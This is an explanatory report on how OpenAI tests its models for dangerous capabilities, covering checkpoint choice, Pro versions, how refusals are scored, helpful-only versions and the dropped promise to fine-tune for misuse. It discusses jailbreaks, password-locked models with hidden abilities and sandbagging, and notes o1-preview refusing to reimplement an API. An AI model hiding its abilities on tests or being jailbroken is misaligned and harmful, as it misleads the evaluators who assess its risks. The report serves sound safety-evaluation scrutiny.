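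The point about automation is stronger, at least for automated tests. A test that once took an engineer a week to set up may now run overnight. Automation does little to speed up studies of people, or an outside expert's search for weaknesses that nobody has thought to test for. The GPT-4 comparison is also limited evidence, because it comes from anonymous sources and compares an unusually long testing period with unusually short ones. But OpenAI's own account of o3, published a few days after the article, also suggests that testing was short. METR's work on o3 and o4-mini spanned 15 days.

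To address the complaints about both time and checkpoints, OpenAI would have to postpone the launch and give testers months with the finished model. The *Financial Times*'s sources said that the company was hurrying to keep up with competitors. Without a delay, testers can have either months with a model that is still changing or a short time with the finished one. The sensible compromise is to do the slow work early and then use fast tests to check whether the finished model's capabilities have changed.

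### How OpenAI changed its practice

OpenAI had begun to move toward that compromise before the article appeared. Its o3-mini card of January 2025 listed the checkpoints from the start, and OpenAI ran nearly all the tests on the launched version. It used the near-final checkpoint for red teaming and for two persuasion tests that relied on human raters, which are the hardest kinds of test to repeat at the last minute.

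OpenAI made another exception for o3-mini's best result on SWE-bench Verified. A non-final checkpoint scored 61% with an internal set of tools, while the launched version scored 39% in a simpler harness. OpenAI said that the two checkpoints differed only slightly, so the harness probably accounts for most of the gap. It cited the model's performance on this test when it raised o3-mini to Medium for autonomy, a rating none of its earlier models had received. Using the unfinished version was cautious in this case because its score counted toward a higher rating. A strong score from any checkpoint is good evidence that the released model can do the same, unless later training has removed the ability.

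For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI tested throughout training and on intermediate checkpoints, then ran "a final automated eval sweep on the launch candidates." This is close to the procedure the formula requires, because the final sweep can detect a jump in capability between versions. Doing the same for o1 would have addressed most of the complaint about that model.

Even when OpenAI tests several versions of a model, some tests do not cover all of them. OpenAI wrote that it gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and the launch candidates, but it described METR's evaluation as covering only earlier checkpoints. The launch candidates also refused every operational planning question in OpenAI's long-form test on biological threats, so OpenAI had to use helpful-only versions to measure ability there. Tests of the exact released model therefore cannot measure its ability on the most sensitive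 questions.

### "Pro" configurations

OpenAI also sells some models in a "Pro" version, which costs more and takes longer to answer. A Pro version has the same underlying model as the standard one but uses what OpenAI calls parallel test-time compute. Outsiders understand this to mean that the system works through a problem several times at once and then picks or assembles the best answer. The Pro version may score differently from the standard one on the same test.

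Suppose a model solves a problem in 30% of attempts. Over eight independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. A system that picks one of the eight answers would score 94% if it always recognized a right answer and 30% if it chose at random, so the benefit of the extra attempts depends on how well it can tell right answers from wrong ones.

In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), Parv Mahajan and a co-author accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 without publishing any safety tests of it. The system card covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking, the standard version. They had discovered the issue after spending $6,000 to run a set of biology tests on GPT-5.2 Pro, which they had mistakenly used instead of the cheaper GPT-5.2 Thinking. The Pro version did noticeably better, and they could find no official results to compare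 it with. They estimated that GPT-5.2 Pro had been the best available model for about two months on biology tasks with both harmful and legitimate uses.

Commenters pointed out that OpenAI had done this before, and openly, and Mahajan and the co-author corrected their post. When OpenAI launched o3-pro in 2025, it referred readers to the o3 card because the underlying model was the same. In the GPT-5 card, it said it hadn't repeated most tests on the Pro version because the standard model's results were "strong proxies". It made an exception for biology, where GPT-5 was close to the High threshold and extra compute might have pushed it over. Mahajan and the co-author accepted that they had probably been looking at a different way of running a model rather than a different model. They still recommended that someone test the Pro versions, though they considered it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4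 Pro posed a catastrophic risk.

The best argument for OpenAI's approach is that a proper test of the standard model already covers Pro. Anyone with access to the standard model can ask it the same question many times and have it choose among the answers, so a sound ruling has to account for that, whether or not OpenAI sells the result as a product. Some tests do, such as the hacking challenges, where OpenAI counts a success in any of 12 attempts. A system that made 12 attempts and had to guess which one worked could score no higher. But a biology test that scores single answers doesn't account for this, and a Pro version could do considerably better on it.

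Critics can use the same argument in reply. If Pro is just a better way of drawing answers out of the same model, it is a form of elicitation, and OpenAI had it ready to use. In version 2 of its framework, the company committed to testing with the highest-capability settings. A Pro score would replace part of the guess about *g* with a measurement. Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, objected to the lack of an o3-pro card because a *system* card should cover more than the model. He thought OpenAI should have said so if it had decided a full assessment wasn't worth the time.

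OpenAI made its approach more explicit in *GPT-5.5* (2026), a system card from April. It again treated the standard model's results as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro's, but tested Pro separately where it judged that the setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, considered this fine in most cases and said he would point out where he was suspicious. He was less critical than he had been about o3-pro, when he wanted the Pro scores on the charts.

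The remaining disagreement is about how OpenAI decides when a separate test is worthwhile. In the GPT-5 biology tests, its reason was that the model was close to a threshold. This is a good criterion, because a few extra points can change the ruling when a model is that close. But it works only if the standard model's score is reliable enough to show that the model is close.

### Versions in the Astra card

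A model can also change after its launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that scores published at a launch describe the version evaluated then, and that scores given for older models may come from later versions. Two cards can therefore list different numbers under the same model name, as happened with o1, and a reader tracing a model's progress has to find out which version each number describes. The Astra card helps by opening with a dated log of changes, whereas the o1 card gives the date OpenAI added the checkpoint section only in a footnote.

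Astra's rating also changes what is at stake in testing an unfinished model. With o1, an intermediate checkpoint was a stand-in for the product people would use. But a model at the Critical threshold needs safeguards during development, so OpenAI must protect its checkpoints too. Before Astra's launch, the company determined that the model might reach Critical in cybersecurity. It then encrypted the checkpoints, restricted access to them, and paused internal work that didn't meet the new rules. These protections would have come too late if OpenAI had waited for a finished version before testing. If it had tested an early checkpoint badly, the resulting low score would have applied to a model its staff were already running.

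## Testing a model without refusals

Tests for dangerous abilities contain many requests that safety training teaches a model to refuse. Most of these tests give points only for correct answers, so a model that refuses to answer a question scores the same as one that doesn't know the answer.

Refusals can completely hide a model's ability in a test. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, has a task in which a model tries to get around the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. Pre-release versions of OpenAI's models, including GPT-6 Astra, refused every request in this task, even with OpenAI's external filters switched off. But a version of GPT-6 Astra without biological safeguards scored 72.8%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

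A refusal is also easier for an attacker to overcome than a lack of knowledge. Attackers look for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer despite being trained to refuse. OpenAI put o1 in an online arena where people tried to get it to produce violent content, self-harm content and malicious code, and 5–6% of their submissions succeeded. An attacker can keep trying until something works. So *C*, the score a determined attacker could get, has to include questions that the released model refuses.

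### Scoring a refusal

Whether Astra passes the tacit knowledge test depends on how testers score its refusals. OpenAI asked the model 60 questions, and it got 38 right, or 63%, which is below the 80% threshold. It refused or only partly answered about 16 others. SecureBio generally leaves refusals out, which would make the score 38 out of 44, or 86%. OpenAI counted them as correct, which made it 54 out of 60, or 90%. Both scores are above the threshold.

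Both rules rely on an assumption about answers the model never gave. Leaving refusals out assumes the model would have done equally well on the refused questions, which are probably the most sensitive and may be harder. Counting refusals as correct gives the highest score the model could have reached just by being willing to answer, but a model that refused everything would score 100%. OpenAI attributed the large jumps in some of Astra's reported scores mostly to its safety training, not to greater ability.

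Testers also have to recognize a refusal before they can adjust for it. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced safety training called safe completions, which lets a model give a limited answer instead of refusing outright. A vague answer is harder to classify than an outright refusal, and if testers don't recognize it as a refusal, they still score it as wrong.

Testing a helpful-only model replaces these assumptions with a measurement. However, that model goes through different post-training, so it is not simply the released model with its refusals switched off.

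### The o1 tests, version by version

For o1, OpenAI used helpful-only models in some tests and safety-trained models in others. The table shows which version's results OpenAI described for each of the main tests.

| Test | Version | Result for o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | Helpful-only | Strong on four of the five stages of making a threat, poor on the first, ideation |
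| Comparison with experts' answers to those questions | Helpful-only | Judges preferred o1's answers for accuracy 75% of the time |
| Designing new chemical or biological weapons | Helpful-only | Experts rated 22 of 34 scenarios Medium and 12 Low |
| Conversations about nuclear and radiological weapons | Helpful-only | Experts rated 10 of 42 Medium and 32 Low |
| Virology troubleshooting with images | Safety-trained | 59% |
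| Open-ended ProtocolQA | Both | Safety-trained version about 2 points higher |
| Political persuasion | Helpful-only | Readers preferred o1's messages to GPT-4o's 47% of the time |
| Hacking challenges | Safety-trained | 13% at both collegiate and professional level |
| Machine-learning competitions, 10 attempts | Both | 27% helpful-only, 24% safety-trained |

OpenAI mostly used the helpful-only version for questions openly about weapons. In the comparison with experts, it collected judgments on both versions but left out the safety-trained models' overall scores because those models consistently refused at certain stages. The safety-trained o1 also refused the political persuasion task. In the nuclear conversations, it refused every prompt that experts had rated Medium or High.

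On tests that look like ordinary work, the two versions differed little, and neither was always ahead. This makes it less worrying that OpenAI gave no helpful-only score for the virology questions. The hacking challenges are more worrying because they ask a model to break into something. OpenAI didn't say whether or how often o1 refused them. In its 2026 playbook, OpenAI recommends that test reports explain whether refusals affected the results and how many samples they compromised.

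In the autonomy tests in the o1 system card, o1-preview frequently refused to reimplement OpenAI's API, which lowered its scores on some subtasks.

Refusals may also have affected a small study of human experts. Six biologists spent a week answering the long-form threat questions with o1's help, and all six found it significantly more useful than the internet alone. OpenAI said that "o1" meant the safety-trained version unless otherwise noted, and it didn't note otherwise for this study. If the biologists used that version, it refused some of the questions, and the study understated how much a jailbroken o1 could help.

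The Safety Advisory Group rated the safety-trained and helpful-only versions of o1 the same in every category, "to err on the side of caution," so o1's refusals did not lower its risk ratings.

### A helpful-only model that scored zero

Removing a model's refusals doesn't guarantee that testing will reveal what it can do. OpenAI tested whether its models could handle a lab assistant's computer work, including a task that involved finding an Ebola genome in a public database and reporting the first 60 letters of the sequence. o1-preview scored 100% with safety training and 0% without it.

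Refusals can't explain this gap, because the version trained to refuse was the one that succeeded. OpenAI offered no explanation. Its helpful-only models go through different post-training, so this one may have missed some practice in following instructions or using tools. The full o1 scored 83% both with and without safety training, so a helpful-only model need not lose the skill. (The numbers are rough. OpenAI described them as success rates over 10 attempts, which could not produce 83%.)

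A tester who had just the helpful-only version of o1-preview would have concluded that the model couldn't look up a genome. The obvious remedy is to test both versions and use the better score, as OpenAI did when it tested whether Astra could predict the effects of changes to a protein. The released model scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35, so OpenAI reported 0.40.

But the higher of the two models' scores can still be too low. Suppose a task requires ten competent tool calls and one piece of dangerous advice. The released, safety-trained model refuses to give the advice, and the helpful-only model gets a tool call wrong, so both score zero. An attacker who jailbreaks the released model might get both the advice and the correct tool calls. To rule this out, testers need a helpful-only model that uses tools as well as the released model does, or they have to jailbreak the released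 model themselves.

### What removing refusals revealed about o3

On the long-form biological threat questions, o3's launch candidate refused every operational planning step. OpenAI reported that the helpful-only versions of o3 and o4-mini both scored above 20% in all five categories of the test. Some of those scores were presumably much higher, since the test was close to saturation.

On open-ended ProtocolQA, the median expert scored 42%. Of the o3 and o4-mini versions that OpenAI tested, only the helpful-only o3 with web browsing did better. None reached the experts' consensus score of 54%. If OpenAI had not tested the helpful-only version with browsing, it would have reported that o3 did worse than the median expert.

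Browsing makes the result harder to interpret. OpenAI had adapted the questions from a published set, so a model with web access might find the answers instead of working them out. OpenAI warned of this problem across its tests. A novice could also search the web, but wouldn't find a published answer for the faults in their own experiment. The result is decent evidence that o3 was near the level of a median expert on this test, and weaker evidence that it exceeded that level.

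OpenAI ruled that o3 was below the High threshold, but warned that several of its biology tests indicated that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help. When models are this close to the threshold, the choice of which version to test could easily affect the ruling.

In cybersecurity, removing refusals made less difference. OpenAI tested versions of o3 and o4-mini with and without refusals on a simulated attack on an online retailer's network. No version completed the attack unaided or with a rough plan as a hint, so refusals were not the only obstacle.

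### The weaker of two kinds of training

Critics such as Adler want testers to go beyond removing refusals and also fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. Training a model not to refuse reveals what it can already do but gives it no practice at the task. Task-specific fine-tuning provides that practice, so it can raise the model's score further.

OpenAI's table of lab-assistant tasks contains a small hint of the difference. Of the 12 combinations of model and harness listed, only a fine-tuned GPT-4o ever completed a task involving AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures. GPT-4o was older and generally weaker than the o1 models, all of which scored zero on the task. The evidence is thin, because the fine-tuned model succeeded only 10% of the time and failed both of the other tasks, and OpenAI didn't describe the fine-tuning.

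There is a reasonable case for stopping at a helpful-only model rather than also training it on the dangerous task. Attackers can't freely retrain a model that runs on OpenAI's servers, so they can expect a jailbreak to get them, at most, roughly the help a well-made helpful-only model would give without one. Task-specific training also takes more work, since someone has to produce good examples of each dangerous task, while one helpful-only model can be used for every test. It also creates a model that would be more dangerous than the one under test if it leaked.

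This case depends on attackers never getting the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief could retrain a stolen model, and anyone can retrain gpt-oss, which OpenAI released for download. The case also depends on the quality of the helpful-only model, and o1-preview's score of zero shows that OpenAI hasn't always made a good one. So even for a hosted model, removing refusals only partly closes the elicitation gap.

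### Newer models and outside testers

OpenAI decided to treat GPT-5's main reasoning model and all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biology. If a company already intends to treat a model as High, it loses little by counting refusals as correct, since that can only raise the score. OpenAI took this approach in Astra's High-level biology tests. The adjustment moved only the tacit knowledge score across its threshold. Two other tests were above their thresholds even on the raw scores, and open-ended ProtocolQA rose from 41% to 45%, still below its threshold of 54%.

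To rule that Astra was below Critical in biology, OpenAI needed a better idea of what the model could do. It said it had trained its models to refuse many requests in this area, so it reported results from a helpful-only version. It gave scores for both versions on three tests besides the protein test. The helpful-only model did slightly better at predicting which coronaviruses would enter which animals' cells (0.45 against 0.42) and at forecasting mutations in a virus that infects bacteria. Both versions scored zero on a protein-binding test that OpenAI was retiring. Neither version reached the threshold on any of the four tests, so the choice between them didn't affect the ruling.

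OpenAI listed only scaffolding and prompting as its general elicitation methods for Astra. Its list for o3 had included custom post-training, with the helpful-only model as the example. OpenAI clearly used a helpful-only version of Astra, so the shorter list doesn't mean it had stopped removing refusals.

In 2024, OpenAI gave helpful-only models to outside specialists it had commissioned to test o1's knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The specialists rated the conversations against OpenAI's thresholds. OpenAI did not mention a helpful-only model among the versions of o3 it gave to independent assessors.

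SecureBio has since had such access for at least three models. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests of a representative launch candidate and a "railfree" (helpful-only) version of the same checkpoint. SecureBio also received railfree versions of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. For GPT-6.2, it got access on October 26, 2026, and delivered its final report 18 days later, four days before the launch. OpenAI suggested ways to draw out the model's best performance, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

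SecureBio tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, which let it measure the model's ability separately from its willingness to answer. On the DNA-screening task, the railfree version scored 69.8%, slightly below its predecessor. With the external filters off, an early safety-trained version refused only 2.1% of requests, while previous models had refused them all. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. On a virology knowledge test, four versions with different safeguards all scored between about 59% and 62%, excluding refusals, which suggests that the safeguards affected the model's willingness to answer far more than its knowledge.

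The evidence of outside access is weaker for cybersecurity. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra's hacking ability before the model launched, but OpenAI did not say whether Irregular had a version without refusals. Astra still scored high enough for a Critical rating, and refusals could only have lowered its scores. The same omission would matter much more for a model that OpenAI had judged to be below the threshold.

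## Training the model for the dangerous task, and OpenAI's 2025 change of commitment

In December 2023, OpenAI promised to test versions of its models that it had fine-tuned for particular dangerous tasks. In April 2025, it dropped the general promise and mentioned such training only as an example of how to test a model whose weights it plans to release. How much the change matters depends on how much the training raises test scores, and on whether anyone outside the testing team could do similar training.

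### How the training works

Testers start by collecting data. Suppose they want to know how well a model could help someone find the fault in a failed laboratory procedure. They gather several hundred descriptions of failed experiments, and experts write a good answer to each. The testers keep some of these examples for the test and train the model on the rest. If the same examples appeared in both sets, the model could score well just by memorizing the answers.

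In training, a program checks how likely the model is to give the expert's answer, then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make that answer more likely. For a question *x* and an expert answer *y*, it tries to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = −log *p*(*y* | *x*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives the answer. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 4.6 when *p* is 1% and about 0.7 when *p* is 50%. Over many examples, the adjustments change how the model handles questions of this kind, including ones it has never seen.

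When testers can't write good answers but can recognize a success, they can use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Hacking challenges suit this method because the model either finds the hidden text or doesn't. For the method to work, the model must succeed occasionally, because otherwise there is nothing to strengthen.

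The testers then give the model the questions they set aside, with the same harness and budget as before. If its score rises from 35% to 55%, the elicitation gap in the first test was at least 20 points. It could be larger, since better data might have raised the score further.

Prompting can bring out some of a model's ability at a task. Testers can describe the task carefully and include a few worked examples, but a model can read only so much text at once. OpenAI's *Model optimization*, a guide for its customers, says one advantage of fine-tuning is that a developer can supply more examples than would fit in a single request. Prompting also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a bad habit can persist. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, kept calling a tool that didn't exist even after repeated corrections. The obvious next step is to train the model on correct tool calls.

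Fine-tuning can also help testers estimate how much ability they are still missing. In *Fine-tuning best practices*, OpenAI tells customers to expect a similar improvement each time they double the number of examples, and suggests training once on half the data and once on all of it to measure this. Suppose a model scores 40% after training on 200 examples and 46% after training on 400. Testers would then expect it to score about 58% after two more doublings, to 1,600 examples. If the threshold *T* is 60%, that leaves a margin of only two percentage points. The pattern can't continue forever, and the advice is about ordinary products, but it gives testers a way to base *g*, the largest plausible elicitation gap, on a measurement.

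The results of fine-tuning also depend on the quality of the data. OpenAI warns customers that if the people who wrote the examples agreed with each other only 70% of the time, the model probably won't do better than that. A low score after fine-tuning may therefore reflect poor examples rather than a lack of ability.

A high score can also be ambiguous. If 20 examples produce a large jump, the model almost certainly had the ability already, but if it took 100,000, the testers may have taught it something new. For a safety ruling, it matters more whether an attacker could get similar data and train the model on it, because that attacker would gain the ability whether the training revealed it or created it.

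### Experiments on models with a hidden ability

Nobody knows the full ability of an ordinary model, so nobody can check whether a given technique has drawn all of it out. Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues got around this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) by making models whose full ability they knew. They trained each model to do a task as well as it could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They measured each model's score with the password, then tried to reach that score without it.

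Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to restore the whole ability. Training on one locked skill could also unlock others, even some locked with a different password. When the researchers had no demonstrations and could only grade the model's attempts, reinforcement learning still often recovered the ability. They warned that fine-tuning may be unreliable without good demonstrations, which could be unavailable if, for example, the model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people demonstrating the task.

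Felix Hofstätter, Teun van der Weij and colleagues made the hidden abilities harder to recover in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). They built ordinary password-locked models and others using a method based on circuit breaking, which disrupts the internal activity a model relies on for a task. They compared fine-tuning with prompting and with activation steering, in which researchers alter a model's internal signals while it is running. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model, while steering did not. On a coding task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken models. The researchers concluded that evaluators should fine-tune whenever they can.

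These experiments show that training can bring out an ability in a model that prompting doesn't. The difference between the two tasks matters for OpenAI because helping with an attack is more like writing a program than answering a multiple-choice question. Even if prompting works well on multiple-choice questions, testers can't assume it will work as well on longer tasks.

The experiments don't show how large the gap is in any of OpenAI's models. The researchers used much smaller models and deliberately hid the abilities, so they knew there was something to find. When an ordinary model underperforms, the cause is more likely to be too little training on the task than a deliberately hidden ability, and a handful of demonstrations may improve its performance less. The experiments more closely resemble sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

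### OpenAI's promise in the beta framework

OpenAI said in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) that it wanted its scores before mitigations to reflect the "worst known case" for each type of risk. It would therefore test base models with tailored prompts, as well as "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector," such as hacking or biology, with no safety measures in place. OpenAI said it would repeat the tests as often as needed to catch any significant change in ability, including whenever a model's effective training compute more than doubled.

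Elsewhere in the beta, OpenAI wrote more loosely that "fine-tuning or other domain-specific enhancements" might draw out more of a model's ability, and that it would test these enhanced models. On its own, that wording could let the company use better prompts instead of training. But in the passage on scores before mitigations, OpenAI lists tailored prompts and fine-tuned versions separately and promises both. At least one outside reader understood this as a promise to train. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, described the tests as involving "fine-tuning for dangerous capabilities" before measurement.

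The beta also gives a reason to test such versions of a model even when OpenAI hosts the model on its own servers. OpenAI used the score before mitigations to decide how strongly to protect a model against theft. A thief with a copy of the weights could train the model for any purpose, so a test of the danger of theft should include that training.

### Adler's review of the published reports

In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025), published while the beta was still in force, Adler argued that AI companies underestimate the risks of their models because they don't test task-specific versions. Only OpenAI had committed to doing so, and he called its vision "truly laudable and great," but he couldn't tell from the public reports whether it was following through. He wanted every leading company to run such tests, and said that a company unwilling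 or unable to do so could still make many intermediate improvements.

OpenAI's January 2025 system card for o3-mini illustrates his concern. OpenAI wrote that it aimed to test the "worst known case," a phrase from the beta, and listed custom post-training among its methods. That term can mean either training a model for a task or merely training it not to refuse. OpenAI later used the term in the o3 card, with a helpful-only model as the example, so the o3-mini card doesn't establish that anyone had fine-tuned o3-mini for a dangerous task.

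In the o3-mini card's biological results, OpenAI labeled only one model as fine-tuned, the older GPT-4o. The card added four o3-mini entries to the lab-assistant tasks, but all four scored zero on the AlphaFold task, where the fine-tuned GPT-4o's 10% remained the only score above zero.

| Model and setup | AlphaFold task | Finding an Ebola genome | Ordering DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 10% | 0% | 0% |
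| GPT-4o, with a browser harness | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| o3-mini, helpful-only | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, helpful-only, with a browser harness | 0% | 92% | 92% |

Without fine-tuning, o3-mini did far better than the fine-tuned GPT-4o on two of the three tasks, at least in some setups. If fine-tuning helped the weaker model occasionally succeed with AlphaFold, it might have helped the stronger one more. OpenAI could have tested this by fine-tuning o3-mini on the same data, but it reported no such result.

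The table can't show how much the training helped GPT-4o, though. The version without fine-tuning used a browser harness, so the two entries may differ in more than training. One success in ten attempts is also consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. OpenAI wrote that the fine-tuned model could occasionally complete a task but "often gets derailed." The result is weak evidence that fine-tuning makes a model dangerous, but better evidence that OpenAI had the means to fine-tune a model for such tasks. OpenAI published no comparable result for the newer model that the card was about.

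Adler acknowledged that it was unclear whether OpenAI had followed through. OpenAI might have run tests that it didn't publish. But it published plenty of other detail in these cards, and a good result from a fine-tuned version would have strengthened its case that the model was safe. The cards contain little sign that OpenAI kept the beta's commitment, but readers can't verify that OpenAI broke it.

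In a comment on Adler's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI in 2022, said he had warned when his team was starting its work on dangerous-capability tests that the whole effort would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of it. By his account, everyone agreed that they would use fine-tuning eventually and weaker techniques until then. Almost three years later, he was surprised and sad that fine-tuning was still not the norm. This is one person's recollection, but it is consistent with the beta, in which OpenAI made the plan its policy.

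### The *Financial Times* report and OpenAI's answer

The *Financial Times* raised the same issue in its April 2025 article about shorter testing times. According to The Decoder's summary, the article reported that OpenAI had run these specialized tests only on older, less capable models, leaving it unclear how o1 or o3-mini would have performed after similar training. The tests require fine-tuning, custom datasets and outside experts.

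According to The Decoder, OpenAI replied that there was no standardized requirement for processes such as fine-tuning, and that it followed best practices and documented them transparently.

The first part of the reply was true of the industry, since no law or common standard specified how AI companies should fine-tune a model for a safety test. But OpenAI's own requirement in the beta was still in force, and the criticism was that OpenAI hadn't met it. The lack of an outside standard might explain OpenAI's choice of fine-tuning method, but not why the o3-mini card contained a result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o and none for a fine-tuned o3-mini.

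The claim about transparency is only partly convincing. OpenAI disclosed in the o3-mini card that the fine-tuned model was GPT-4o, which made the critics' argument possible. But it didn't disclose what data it used or how long it trained the model, so a reader can't tell whether the 10% came from a serious attempt.

### What changed in version 2

OpenAI published version 2 of the framework on April 15, 2025. Four days earlier, Chivers (2025) had summarized the *Financial Times* article in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*. Despite the awkward timing, the change was probably not a response to the article, since a policy of more than 20 pages was probably well advanced by then.

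In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI says its tests should vary with the access an attacker is likely to have, for example by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released." The testing instructions don't mention fine-tuning a model for a dangerous task anywhere else.

| Situation | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI keeps the model on its own servers | Test versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse | Test a version that almost never refuses, with the highest settings and best available harnesses; no explicit duty to fine-tune |
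| OpenAI releases the weights | Same duty as for any other model | Fine-tuning given as an example of suitable testing |
| OpenAI lets users fine-tune an existing model | No separate rule | May bring the model back under review |
| OpenAI fine-tunes a model that it has ruled below High | No separate rule | Ordinarily no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in ability |

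OpenAI therefore dropped its explicit promise to fine-tune every model it evaluated, along with the requirement to tailor a version to each kind of misuse. A weaker commitment remains for models with released weights, but it is worded with "should" and mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what might be appropriate. OpenAI did carry out such training for gpt-oss later in 2025, and METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) examined how.

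Version 2 does not forbid fine-tuning a hosted model, and the Safety Advisory Group can still ask for it as part of a deep dive. But outsiders can no longer point to a specific commitment and ask for the result.

OpenAI's own list of changes leaves this out. In the closest entry, OpenAI says that it has provided "more detail on our capability elicitation approach" and will consider a range of techniques, but does not mention that the earlier version had promised one technique in particular. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, warned readers not to rely on the list because it was incomplete.

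OpenAI did record other reductions in its list of key changes. It said it was giving safety drills a lower priority and would no longer judge safeguards by rerunning capability tests on the protected model. The list doesn't look like an attempt to hide every retreat. But fine-tuned versions had been central to how the beta defined a worst-case test, so the list should have included the removal of the promise to test them.

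Adler wrote on X that "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments" (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). He also said that he was happy overall to see the framework updated, and that the update had probably taken a lot of work and wasn't strictly required.

CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing on OpenAI's newest model release* quotes him conceding that people could "totally disagree" about whether companies need to test fine-tuned models. He also wrote that it was better for OpenAI to remove a commitment than to keep it and not follow it, but he wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had backed off.

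The concession separates the complaint about honesty from the complaint about safety. If OpenAI wasn't running the tests, deleting the promise made its policy more accurate and didn't make its models any less safe. The complaint about honesty is then mostly about the missing entry in the list of changes, which OpenAI could have fixed with one sentence. The complaint about safety is about the tests themselves, and would remain even if OpenAI had announced the change prominently.

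OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered either complaint directly. When CyberScoop asked about its policies, a spokesperson pointed to passages in version 2 about severe harms and about which releases the framework covers. The exchange concerned GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released that month without a safety report. The passages explain why OpenAI might not run the full set of tests on a model it considers behind the frontier, but not why it would test a frontier model without fine-tuning it.

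OpenAI announced another revision of the framework in 2026. By then it had released several generations of models under version 2, beginning with o3 and o4-mini.

### Cost and the lack of an agreed method

The promise in the beta would have been expensive to keep. It covered four categories of risk, and OpenAI would have needed suitable data for each kind of misuse it wanted to test, plus a new round of training whenever a model improved significantly. Some of that data would itself be dangerous. A good set of worked answers about producing a pathogen is close to a manual for producing one, and few people are qualified to write it.

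The pace of releases made this harder. In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it could develop and deploy better models more often than ever and needed tests that could keep up. It planned to rely on automated tests, with occasional deeper studies to check them. Task-specific training is hard to fit into such a schedule if testers have to start from scratch each time.

Testers usually don't have to start over with each model. They can use a dataset built for one model to train the next, so experts do most of their work once. Greenblatt and colleagues' results suggest that a few demonstrations can sometimes be enough, at least where the model already has the ability. OpenAI could also limit the training to cases where it might change the conclusion. If the threshold on a test is 80%, fine-tuning is unlikely to matter for a model that scores 20%, but it might for one that scores 65%.

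OpenAI's point that the field has no standard method is fair too. Two competent teams could choose different data, train for different lengths of time and get quite different scores. Neither could be sure that its training had brought out everything the model could do. A standard would also have to specify when training stops revealing an ability and starts teaching one.

But nobody has agreed on how to build the best harness either, and two teams' harnesses would also produce different scores. OpenAI still commits in version 2 to using the best harnesses available at the time. It could make an equally modest commitment about fine-tuning, such as using the best method it has and describing it in the system card. The lack of a standard is a good reason to hedge the result, but it doesn't justify leaving out the test.

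### Who could retrain the model

OpenAI's decision to match its tests to the access an attacker would have is easier to defend, because testing a version that users of a hosted model couldn't make would overstate the danger those users pose.

The elicitation gap therefore depends on the attacker. Let *g*ₕ be the largest plausible gap for someone using the hosted model, and *g*ᵥ the largest plausible gap for someone who has the weights. *g*ᵥ is at least as large as *g*ₕ, because someone with the weights can do everything a user of the hosted model can and also train the model. Suppose the model scores 45, the threshold is 60, *g*ₕ is 8 and *g*ᵥ is 20. OpenAI can rule the hosted model below the threshold because it could reach only 53, but a stolen copy could reach 65, which is above the threshold.

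Both results are correct, but they support different rulings about the same model. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz therefore argued that OpenAI can clear a model only under the conditions it tested, and should state those conditions in the ruling. For example, OpenAI would say that a model is below High as long as users can't fine-tune it, and would have to test again if that changed.

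Theft is the most obvious way for outsiders to get a model's weights. Under version 2, OpenAI must meet its High standard of security only for models that reach the High threshold, which makes the reasoning partly circular. OpenAI can leave out fine-tuning because outsiders don't have the weights, rate the model below High on the resulting score, and so avoid the framework's requirement to protect the weights to that standard. OpenAI has strong commercial reasons to guard its weights anyway, so they aren't necessarily easy to steal. But the beta used scores from fine-tuned versions to help decide how much security a model needed, and version 2 has no equivalent for hosted models.

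Customers can sometimes retrain a hosted model too, through the paid fine-tuning service described in OpenAI's customer guide. OpenAI keeps the weights and runs the training itself, so it can choose which models to offer and inspect the data that customers upload. Version 2 lists the start of fine-tuning access as a change that can bring a model back under review. Matching tests to access would then mean testing a fine-tuned version, although the framework's only explicit example is the release of weights.

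OpenAI's own staff face none of these restrictions. In a reply to a reader of his post, Adler said that AI companies sometimes have internal versions of a model specialized for a particular field, and don't seem to test those either. He thought it reasonable to expect that they might outperform the general version. Testing them would take less work than what the beta promised, since the company has already trained them.

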